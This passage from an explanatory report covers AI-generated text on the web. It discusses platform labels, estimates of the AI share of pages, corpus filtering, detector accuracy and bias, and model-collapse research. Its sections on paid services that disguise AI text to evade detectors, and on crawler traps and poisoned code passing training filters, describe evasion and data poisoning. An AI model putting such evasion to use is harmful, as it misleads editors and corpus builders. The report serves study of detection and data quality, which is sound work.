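| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Labeling may well have improved, but the two tests used different tools, and the September one was small and used a single new account on each platform. Missing marks only partly explain the remaining failures. In September, 15 of the 17 files carried signals that standard tools could read, yet the platforms labeled only 36 of the 59 uploads. In March, by contrast, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the test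 images and videos from OpenAI, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

For filtering training data, information stored in a file matters more than a label shown on the screen. The Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's generator Sora to eight platforms, and none kept its Content Credentials or let users see them, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files that users download. A developer who collects videos from the other platforms without also recording the labels on each page would lose most of the evidence of which videos are AI-generated.

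Platforms can also mislabel human work as AI-generated. In the policy study, only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal such labels. On the other platforms, a photographer's picture could keep a false label and be left out of any corpus that excludes labeled items.

### Dates

Researchers who need human-written text often use only material from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) keeps only datasets written before that month, and *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) uses web pages from a collection compiled in 2019. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes student essays from a dataset that was online by February 3, 2023. Because that date is two months after the release, the paper also checks 100 of the essays. It found publication dates for 95, of which 92 were from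 before ChatGPT.

A site owner can backdate a page, or replace its text and keep the old date. The owner can't change the date on which an archive such as Common Crawl captured the page, so a copy captured in 2020 is good evidence of what the page contained then.

Publication dates are also often missing. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl scans. Only 10–15% of the pages in a scan had a publication date in their code. A developer who kept only pages with an early publication date would throw out at least 85% of the pages without knowing who wrote them. Capture dates avoid this problem because every page in Common Crawl has one.

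A date cutoff excludes everything people have written since. A model trained only on text from before late 2022 would contain no information about later events, laws, scientific results or software.

### How much of the web is AI-written

How much a developer loses by keeping or discarding recent pages depends on what share of them is AI-written. Published estimates vary from about 10% to about half, mostly because they count different things.

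| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text, in any language | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | The same, English-only pages | 33% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | English-language pages | about 10% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
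| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Newly published English-language websites | about 35% |
| Graphite, early 2025 to March 2026 | New English-language articles and lists | about half |
| He and Govindan, January–July 2026 | English-language sites whose text is mostly AI-generated | 20.9% |

The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes the study by Dolezal and colleagues, who sampled sites from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the figures from Graphite, a company that ran 55,400 articles through three detectors. He and Govindan (2026) give the site-level estimate in *DeGenTWeb* and call it a lower bound because their detector misses text from the newest models.

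AI text makes up a much larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole because most of the web is older than the models, as The Next Web (2026) explains in its report on Pew's findings. Graphite's figure is even higher, probably because it covers only articles and lists, which are easy to generate in bulk.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both teams ran the detector Open Pangram on English pages that Common Crawl captured in the summer of 2026. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, about 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, leaving them out would raise Pew's figure only to about 17%. Visokay and colleagues also extracted each page's main text and adjusted for the AI text that detectors miss. Pew made no such adjustment and used all the body text, which can include menus and footers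 that dilute the signs of AI. Neither study shows how much each choice contributes to the gap.

Some of the 24% is probably human text misclassified as AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share rose by 21.7 percentage points between December 2021 and August 2026, which implies that it started at about 2%, when there was hardly any AI text. The trend is clearer than the level, with the share growing by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

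A page's source also helps indicate whether it contains AI text. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% from the most-linked. Site owners can't easily fake a government address, so this signal is harder to manipulate than a declaration.

### What corpus builders do about AI text

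Many published filters don't check for AI text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, filtered by language, quality, length, likelihood, toxicity and personal data. Some of its 30 sources, such as historical books, are too old to contain AI text, but others, such as research papers and open-source code, are not.

FineWeb, another open corpus, includes Common Crawl scans up to June 2025. By the growth rates above, about 11% of pages with enough text contained AI writing in January of that year. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Two of the scans behind FineWeb had captured 36 such pages, and one of them was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those scans. FineWeb's language filter correctly identified the page as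 English, with 98.5% confidence, but the text was meaningless. The filters used for StarCoder2, a programming model, did worse on code. They let through 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain, even though about two-thirds of the samples that the researchers audited had defects.

Quality filters may even favor AI text. *Gaperon* notes that the DCLM classifier, which was trained on AI-generated instructions, was also used to filter data for the open model OLMo 2. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the same classifier with one trained partly on high-quality synthetic data. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that a model can raise a document's "educational" score by rewriting it in Wikipedia's style, which may be enough to get the document into a training corpus. The paper mentions this type of filtering in connection with Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3.

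These filters seem to remove little AI-written text. In their site-level study, He and Govindan judged only pages that had passed a version of the quality filter for Dolma, an open training corpus, and 20.9% of sites were still mostly AI-written.

The largest laboratories rarely publish full lists of their data filters, so outsiders can't easily judge how they filter. The filters DeepSeek has disclosed don't include one for machine-written text, and Adobe knowingly kept labeled AI images in its training data.

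### Screening whole batches of text

In September 2026, Myakala and colleagues proposed *SynthSentry*, a way to screen text that has no labels, watermarks or dates. It scores batches of documents instead of single ones, so that errors on individual documents tend to average out. It takes three measurements:

- Vocabulary variety, which falls if a model keeps reusing the same words.
- The share of rare words and phrases, which models tend to thin out.
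- Disagreement among three small language models about how predictable each document is. They tend to disagree less about machine text than about human text.

The method then compares these three measurements, written together as f, with those of a sample of text from before generative AI. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)), where μ is the human average and Σ describes how the measurements vary and move together in human text. A batch scores high if it is far from the human average compared with how much human text normally varies. The developer sets a cutoff, for example one that only 5% of human batches would exceed, and removes the highest-scoring batches until the rest of the corpus falls below it.

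The tests were very small. One mixed hand-written sentences with repetitive templates to make 36 corpora. The score ranked them by how much template text they contained with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect), but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. Such crude text is easy to spot, so the test is little evidence of how the score would handle fluent output from a modern chatbot.

When the researchers derived the cutoff from the same 15 documents they had used to calculate the averages, the method flagged 21% of human-style legal, clinical and encyclopedic text instead of the intended 5%. When they set the cutoff using a separate sample of 100 documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every field. Most of this test text came from templates rather than real contracts or medical notes.

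Another experiment showed that filtering out too much text can remove facts a model would otherwise learn. The researchers hid eight made-up facts in a corpus that was 70% synthetic, removed the highest-scoring batches, and trained a small model on the rest. The model recalled nearly all the facts until they had removed 75% of the batches. By then almost no synthetic text was left, and they were deleting the facts.

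Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, without the usual ways of speeding up the work, screening a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours. At that rate, a trillion-token corpus would take 420 to 800 years. Running the three language models only on borderline batches cuts the time by about 62%, and graphics chips could cut it much further, but the researchers had none to test. They also assume that nobody is trying to fool the score, though someone who knows the three measurements could.

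### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 items, of which 300,000 are AI-generated, and a quarter of the AI-generated items are declared as such. The developer removes the declared items, then runs a detector on the rest.

| Step | AI items left | Human items left | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300,000 | 700,000 | 30.0% |
| After removing declared items | 225,000 | 700,000 | 24.3% |
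| Then a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate | 22,500 | 693,000 | 3.1% |
| Or a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate | 112,500 | 693,000 | 14.0% |

The better detector accounts for most of the drop in the AI share, which would still fall to 4.1% without the declarations. Assuming that a quarter of AI content is declared is also generous, since the ratio for scientific papers is roughly one in 40.

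Declared items are a convenient test set because their makers have admitted using AI, but they can mislead a developer about how well the detector works. If the detector catches 90% of declared items but only 50% of undeclared ones, because some suppliers edited out the telltale signs, the developer would expect a corpus with 3.1% AI content and get one with 14.0%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on measured detector accuracy, which varies widely.

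The detector also throws out 7,000 human items, 1% of the human total, and these losses may not be spread evenly. Myakala and colleagues warn that filters like theirs could wrongly flag plain-language material and writing by non-native speakers, both already scarce in training data. If 20,000 of the human items came from non-native writers and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, non-native writing would make up under 3% of the human items but 29% of those lost.

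Filtering also discards more human text for each AI item it removes when AI text is rare. In the example, the better detector removes about 29 AI items for every human one. On government pages, about 5.8% of which contain AI text, the same detector would remove fewer than six AI items for every human one. A developer could reasonably set a stricter cutoff for removal there and accept missing more AI text.

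Capture dates can reduce the loss of human items. If an archive had captured 400,000 of the human items before November 2022, the developer could keep them without running the detector. It would then discard 3,000 human items instead of 7,000, and the AI share would still be 3.1%. Keeping only those 400,000 would remove virtually all the AI content but also discard the other 300,000 human items.

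## Tests of AI-content detectors

In the last example, the filtered corpus contained 3.1% AI content if the detector caught 90% of the AI items, and 14% if it caught 50%. Researchers have tested text detectors enough to know when each detection rate is realistic. Unedited output from familiar models is now easy to catch, but output from a new kind of model, or text that someone has disguised, can be very hard to catch.

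### How detectors work

Some detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects human texts and AI texts, then trains a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram, the detector used in many of the audits described earlier, works this way. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's training data match human texts with AI texts that closely resemble them, so the network can't simply rely on differences in subject.

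Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model and need no labeled examples. A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its output tends to be predictable to other models too, while people choose unlikely words more often. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 20 if a model gives the words of an essay a typical probability of one in 20, and 60 if the typical probability is one in 60. An essay with higher perplexity is more likely to be human. The Binoculars detector compares the predictions of two related models, which partly corrects for subjects that make any text predictable.

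Descriptions of GPTZero, another commercial detector, conflict. The research institute Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use* describes it as a trained neural network.

Both kinds of detector give each text a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-generated. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that the open-source detector GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a cutoff of 0.5, 21% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Raising the cutoff also lets more AI text through, so a false positive rate means little without the recall at the same cutoff.

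### Independent tests on unedited text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. They had four models write passages of matching length and content, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and the open-source detector RoBERTa. At a cutoff of 0.5, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-generated. The commercial detectors did far better, although Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. With cutoffs tuned to each genre, it missed less than 5% in every genre. But Jabarian and Imas tuned those cutoffs on the same passages they were testing, which overstates every detector's accuracy, so the table below uses the fixed cutoff.

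Epoch AI tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, novelists and scientists, all written before 2022. Three recent models wrote on similar topics, once from a short plain request and once imitating a particular author. The detectors caught almost all the text written from plain requests. They missed 10–18% of the imitations, and 24–29% of those in scientific writing.

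The newest comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., December 1, 2026), gave general-purpose AI models a single document and asked who had written it. On 36,427 documents from 24 public test sets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 at Pangram's list price. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, though the results do little to favor its product.

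| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, plain requests | Pangram | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, plain requests | GPTZero | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI, 2026, plain requests | Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% |
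| Desai and colleagues, 2026 | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 3% |
| Desai and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 3% |

The ranges cover the four models whose writing Jabarian and Imas tested. A detector with no false flags among 495 passages could still have a true false-flag rate of up to about 0.6%, but with none among 9,687, the rate could not be much above 0.03%. Desai and colleagues used public test sets, so the general-purpose models may have seen some of them in training. On 200 stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction.

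*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram advertise false positive rates below 1%. The independent tests support both claims for unedited human writing in English. OpenAI said in 2019 that its detector for GPT-2, an early model, was 95% accurate, but later evaluations found much lower accuracy, according to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). The paper also notes that companies selling detectors advertise accuracy of up to 99.6%, mostly without outside verification.

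### Text that people and models both worked on

Detectors do much worse on human text that a model has rewritten. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. It was also tested on 400 rewrites from each version, and it classified 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model, as fully human. Pangram's maker retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

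Detectors also often flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts that a small model had given extremely minor edits, and GPTZero flagged 65%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited abstracts and GPTZero 38–49%. These flags are correct if a journal bans all AI editing, but they are false accusations if it allows authors to fix their grammar with a chatbot.

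Pangram flagged most lightly edited abstracts in one study but passed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites in another. The figures don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and may have used different versions of Pangram.

### How well any detector could do

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

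The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI writing and human writing. For any set of texts, such as all essays that contain the word "delve", an AI text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if AI and human writing follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

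The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates gives the formula:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The best possible AUROC for a detector is 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text. This is 0.875 when TV is 0.5 and 0.68 when TV is 0.2. At 0.68, even an ideal detector would rate an AI text as less likely to be AI than a human one about a third of the time. If an editor can accept only a 1% false positive rate, the detector can catch at most 51% of AI texts when TV is 0.5, and 21% when it is 0.2.

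Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to ordinary web text than text from smaller ones, though they had to simplify the text drastically to estimate the distance. The 2026 tests suggest that TV hasn't shrunk this way for ordinary chatbot output. TV is at least as large as recall minus the false positive rate, so if a detector catches 97% of AI texts with almost no false flags, TV is about 0.97 or more for texts like those in the test sets. TV is probably lower for models that imitate a particular author, which would fit the higher miss rates that Epoch AI found.

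Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but point out that people often have more than one text to judge. Suppose that 60% of AI passages and 40% of human ones have some feature, and that the two kinds don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.2, and a single passage is weak evidence. But if an editor has 100 independent passages from the same source and flags the source when more than half have the feature, the editor catches about 97% of AI sources and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of human ones. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that detection is always possible with enough samples unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

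Detectors also do better on longer texts, which contain more evidence. In the tests by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero missed up to 7% of AI-generated restaurant reviews but none of the résumés, which were about six times as long.

The argument assumes that all the passages have the same origin and are independent of one another. A magazine with one essay from a new freelancer has no other texts to combine it with, and a reporter who uses AI for every third article violates the assumption of a shared origin. Corpus builders are in a better position when they have hundreds of pages from one website, as long as the site doesn't mix human and AI writing.

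### Paying to pass as human

People who can sell their work for more if it passes as human have a reason to pay to disguise AI-generated text. Suppose a magazine pays $230 for an essay, as Business Insider reportedly does, and a disguising service raises the chance that an AI-written essay will pass from 10% to 50%. The service is worth up to $92 to the writer, while a Pangram check costs the magazine about 38 cents. Such services exist, and the academic editing company mentioned earlier has received more and more requests to remove traces of AI.

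False flags add to this demand. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* argues that authors who polish their work within the rules currently face a higher risk of sanctions than those who deliberately evade detection. If that is right, honest authors also have a reason to buy tools that help their text evade detection.

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through one commercial service that disguises AI text. GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published a year later, detectors caught fewer than 4% of disguised AI rewrites. The two studies used different texts, so they don't show that evasion is becoming more effective, but a detector's success against one service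 doesn't guarantee success against another.

Detector companies earn money by catching AI text, so they collect new samples and retrain. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how well detectors catch a new model's text before that retraining, using detectors they built and set to a 1% false positive rate. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the next model's rewrites until Muse-Glimmer, when they caught 3.8%. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own output caught 97.4%. Recall dropped similarly, to 26.6%, when OpenAI moved to GPT-5. For the other 18 versions with predecessors to train on, it stayed above 85%.

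Nobody in that experiment was trying to evade detection, so the falls came from changes in how the models write. The two models that caused the falls also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. A detector company could therefore compare each new model's vocabulary with that of older models to see whether it urgently needs to retrain. The recovery figures apply to new models, and recovery could be harder when people deliberately disguise AI text.

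Nakajima and Mizuno tested two ways of keeping up with every model. When they ran 23 specialized detectors side by side and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged, the false positive rate rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with all 23. A single detector trained on all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

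An editor judges an essay once, when it arrives, using whatever detector is available. A corpus builder can scan the same essay again two years later, when detectors can recognize the model that wrote it. That works only if the newer detectors still recognize older models. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors for the three newest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4, whose output from 2023 is still widespread on the web.

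### How much a flag proves

A flag is weaker evidence that a text is AI-generated when AI text is rarer. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 submissions, 50 of them written by AI, and uses a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 45 of the AI submissions and nine or ten of the 950 human ones, so roughly one in six flagged submissions was written by a human.

Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram had a false positive rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, more than 99% of the flags would be right in the 5% case, which makes screening much easier to defend. The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 on every submission to its track for position papers, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. At Pangram's error rate on PNAS abstracts, the detector would wrongly flag at most about one of the roughly 970 submissions, even if people had written every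 word of them. That rate does not cover drafts that authors wrote themselves and had a chatbot polish, and it does not show how many of the 178 submissions were written that way.

Small error rates also add up for people who submit often. If errors are independent, a freelancer who sends out 50 articles a year has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag when the detector's false positive rate is 1%, but only a 1% chance when it is one in 5,000. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one article may be reacting to the writer's style.

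### Who is wrongly flagged

Early detectors were much more likely to mistake human writing for AI output when the writer was a non-native English speaker. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reprints a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable.

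Many open-source detectors still flag writing by non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on manuscripts by non-native speakers that an editing company had received from 2018 to 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability test. Professional editing by native speakers lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector and raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for another. One of the researchers works for the editing company. The study shows that these tools misjudge non-native writing, but it has no native writers for comparison, so it can't show that they misjudge non-native writing more often. Binoculars has a low rate partly because it flags very little. In the tests by Nakajima and Mizuno, it missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model.

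The best commercial detectors seem to have largely solved this problem for polished English. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 PNAS abstracts, and many PNAS authors aren't native speakers. If non-native speakers wrote at least 500 of those abstracts, Pangram's false positive rate for them was at most 0.2%. But the abstracts had been through journal editing, and a student's first draft may be more likely to be wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) offers some reassurance, because GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave the label "AI" to application essays from before ChatGPT. Both made considerably more errors when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. A school that punishes students for a "mixed" result therefore runs a much bigger risk of punishing them wrongly than one that acts only on "AI".

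Other groups may still be at a disadvantage. Chambers and Kelley found that OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. The gap is small, and the detector dates from 2019. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones said so. Teachers' own suspicions may explain part of the difference. Literature reviews are also especially prone to false flags, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), presumably because they are formulaic.

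Detectors perform worst in languages with few tools of their own. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated, and generally scored human text as more machine-like than machine text. After recalibration on Kazakh writing, detectors that measure how predictable a text is had false positive rates near 1%, but missed much of the machine text.

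### Accusing an author and filtering a corpus

An author whose work is falsely flagged can lose a contract or a degree, and has no simple way to disprove the score. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, was widely mocked for asking the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation didn't stand. Desai and colleagues argue that asking a chatbot would have been reasonable only a few months later, since newer models are good at detecting AI writing and can explain their verdicts.

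Those explanations can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it predated language models. When it used that argument about human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. An explanation gives an accused author something specific to answer, but it isn't independent evidence.

Jabarian and Imas propose that detector users first choose the highest false positive rate they can accept, then set the cutoff to meet it. At a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram met the target without losing much of its recall. Someone building a training corpus can reasonably accept a far higher rate, since a wrong flag usually means losing one page among millions.

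Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side. Together, the detectors caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If 50 of 1,000 abstracts were by AI, the combined screen would flag about 49 of them and 113 human ones, so roughly 70% of the accused authors would be innocent. A corpus builder who deleted all the flagged abstracts, however, would keep 837 human ones and only about one by AI.

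A corpus builder who used the worst Kazakh detector would lose four-fifths of the human text in a language that already has little, and would probably keep a larger share of the machine text.

Price may decide which detectors corpus builders use. At list prices, checking a billion documents of about 750 words would cost roughly $27 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 million with Pangram. Companies can negotiate discounts or check only samples, but builders with smaller budgets will probably rely on free tools, many of which perform far worse than commercial detectors.

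## Training experiments with synthetic data

Corpus builders who can afford only free detectors will let a good deal of AI text through. How much this matters depends on how the text affects the models they train. Researchers usually study this by training a model on human data, having it generate new data, training another model on that data, and repeating the process. They call each round a generation.

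### Why variety shrinks

A simple loop shows the basic mechanism. It draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates their average and their variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. It then draws 100 new numbers from a bell curve with the same average and variance, and repeats. A sample's variance tends to be slightly too small because its members lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With n numbers, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. For n = 100, that is a 1% loss per generation, which leaves about 37% of the original variance after 100 generations.

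Statisticians correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The correction keeps the variance at its original level on average across many loops, but a typical loop still has only about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. A few loops end with far more variance than they started with, which raises the average. The center of the curve also drifts. After 100 generations, its root-mean-square distance from the starting point is one original standard deviation, or about 7 centimeters for men's heights.

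Rare items disappear for a similar reason. If one document in 100 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing no mention of it, and a model trained on that sample can't pass on information about the disease to the next model. Even if every model copied its data perfectly, mentions of the disease would have a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made these effects widely known. They proved that if the sample size never grows, the variance in the bell-curve loop falls to zero with probability one, even with the n − 1 correction. Real models also introduce errors because they can't represent every pattern in the data and because training doesn't find the best possible fit.

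Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. This output became the training data for the next generation of the model. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on human-written test text rose from 20 to 28, meaning that later models predicted real writing less accurately. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

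By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. But even the degraded models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before any fine-tuning, when its perplexity was 115.

The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so dropped unusual wording at every step. Beam search also produces repetitive text, but repetition was not the whole cause of the problem. When the researchers penalized repeated phrases, perplexity rose to about twice the original level.

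### Adding synthetic data to human data

In that loop, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the web is different because old pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. They tested both replacing the data and accumulating it. With accumulation, each model trained on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

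Researchers trained successive generations of language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. When they replaced the earlier data with synthetic text from the latest generation, error on test stories rose with every generation. When they added the synthetic text to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell. They also tried replacing the data with ever larger amounts of purely synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra quantity alone could not make up for losing the original data.

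GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this test was already synthetic. The result shows that a model can tolerate a growing amount of weaker synthetic text if the better original text stays in the training data, but it is less direct evidence about human writing. Accumulation also worked less well for images. In a training loop with photographs of faces, error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

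Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features to a set of outcomes. If the first model trains only on real data and has a test error of 1, the error at generation n when data accumulate is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Generation i adds 1/i² because its data make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and the test error depends on the square of that shift.

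| Generation | Replace all data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The proof assumes ordinary least squares, unrelated input features with equal variance, and at least two more examples than features. Each generation must also add the same number of examples with the same amount of noise. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, for large datasets. Neither proof covers neural networks as large as those used in chatbots.

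A bounded error can still be considerable. When examples greatly outnumber features, an error 64.5% higher is what a developer would get by discarding about 39% of the real data. A developer who could identify the synthetic items would do better to delete them all, which would return the error to 1. In this model, synthetic data never helps, because it adds only noise to the real data.

Larger samples also slow the drift. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that error can stay small over endless generations if the sample size grows somewhat faster than linearly with the number of generations. If the sample in the bell-curve loop with the n − 1 correction grows from 100 numbers to 400, then 900, and so on, the center's root-mean-square drift never exceeds about 0.13 standard deviations.

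### How a small synthetic share can matter

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also study regression but are much more pessimistic. They conclude that as little as 1% synthetic data can be enough to make larger datasets stop helping. They mix real examples with a fixed share p of synthetic ones and let the total grow without limit. Error keeps falling if all the data is real, but with the mixture it levels off at about p² times the error that purely synthetic data would leave.

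The error floor scales with the square of the synthetic share, so a small share leaves a very low floor. Suppose a model trained on unlimited, purely synthetic data would have an error equal to the random noise in the outcomes. At a 1% synthetic share, the floor would be one ten-thousandth of that error. A regression with 1,000 features would need about 10 million examples before its error from limited data fell to that floor, compared with about 100,000 examples at a 10% share. A small share therefore mainly harms developers who have already collected an enormous amount of data, as the largest laboratories have.

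In this theory, bigger models mostly made the problem worse, although extremely large ones were more resistant. Dohmatob and colleagues report that experiments with GPT-2 models on AI-written children's stories agreed with their predictions.

These two results seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about the model that generates the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fit that model to the real data, so its output improves as the real data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues keep the quality of the synthetic data fixed while everything else grows. The web contains both kinds of synthetic data. A chatbot article from 2023 keeps its mistakes for as long as it stays online, while articles from newer models may be closer to good human writing.

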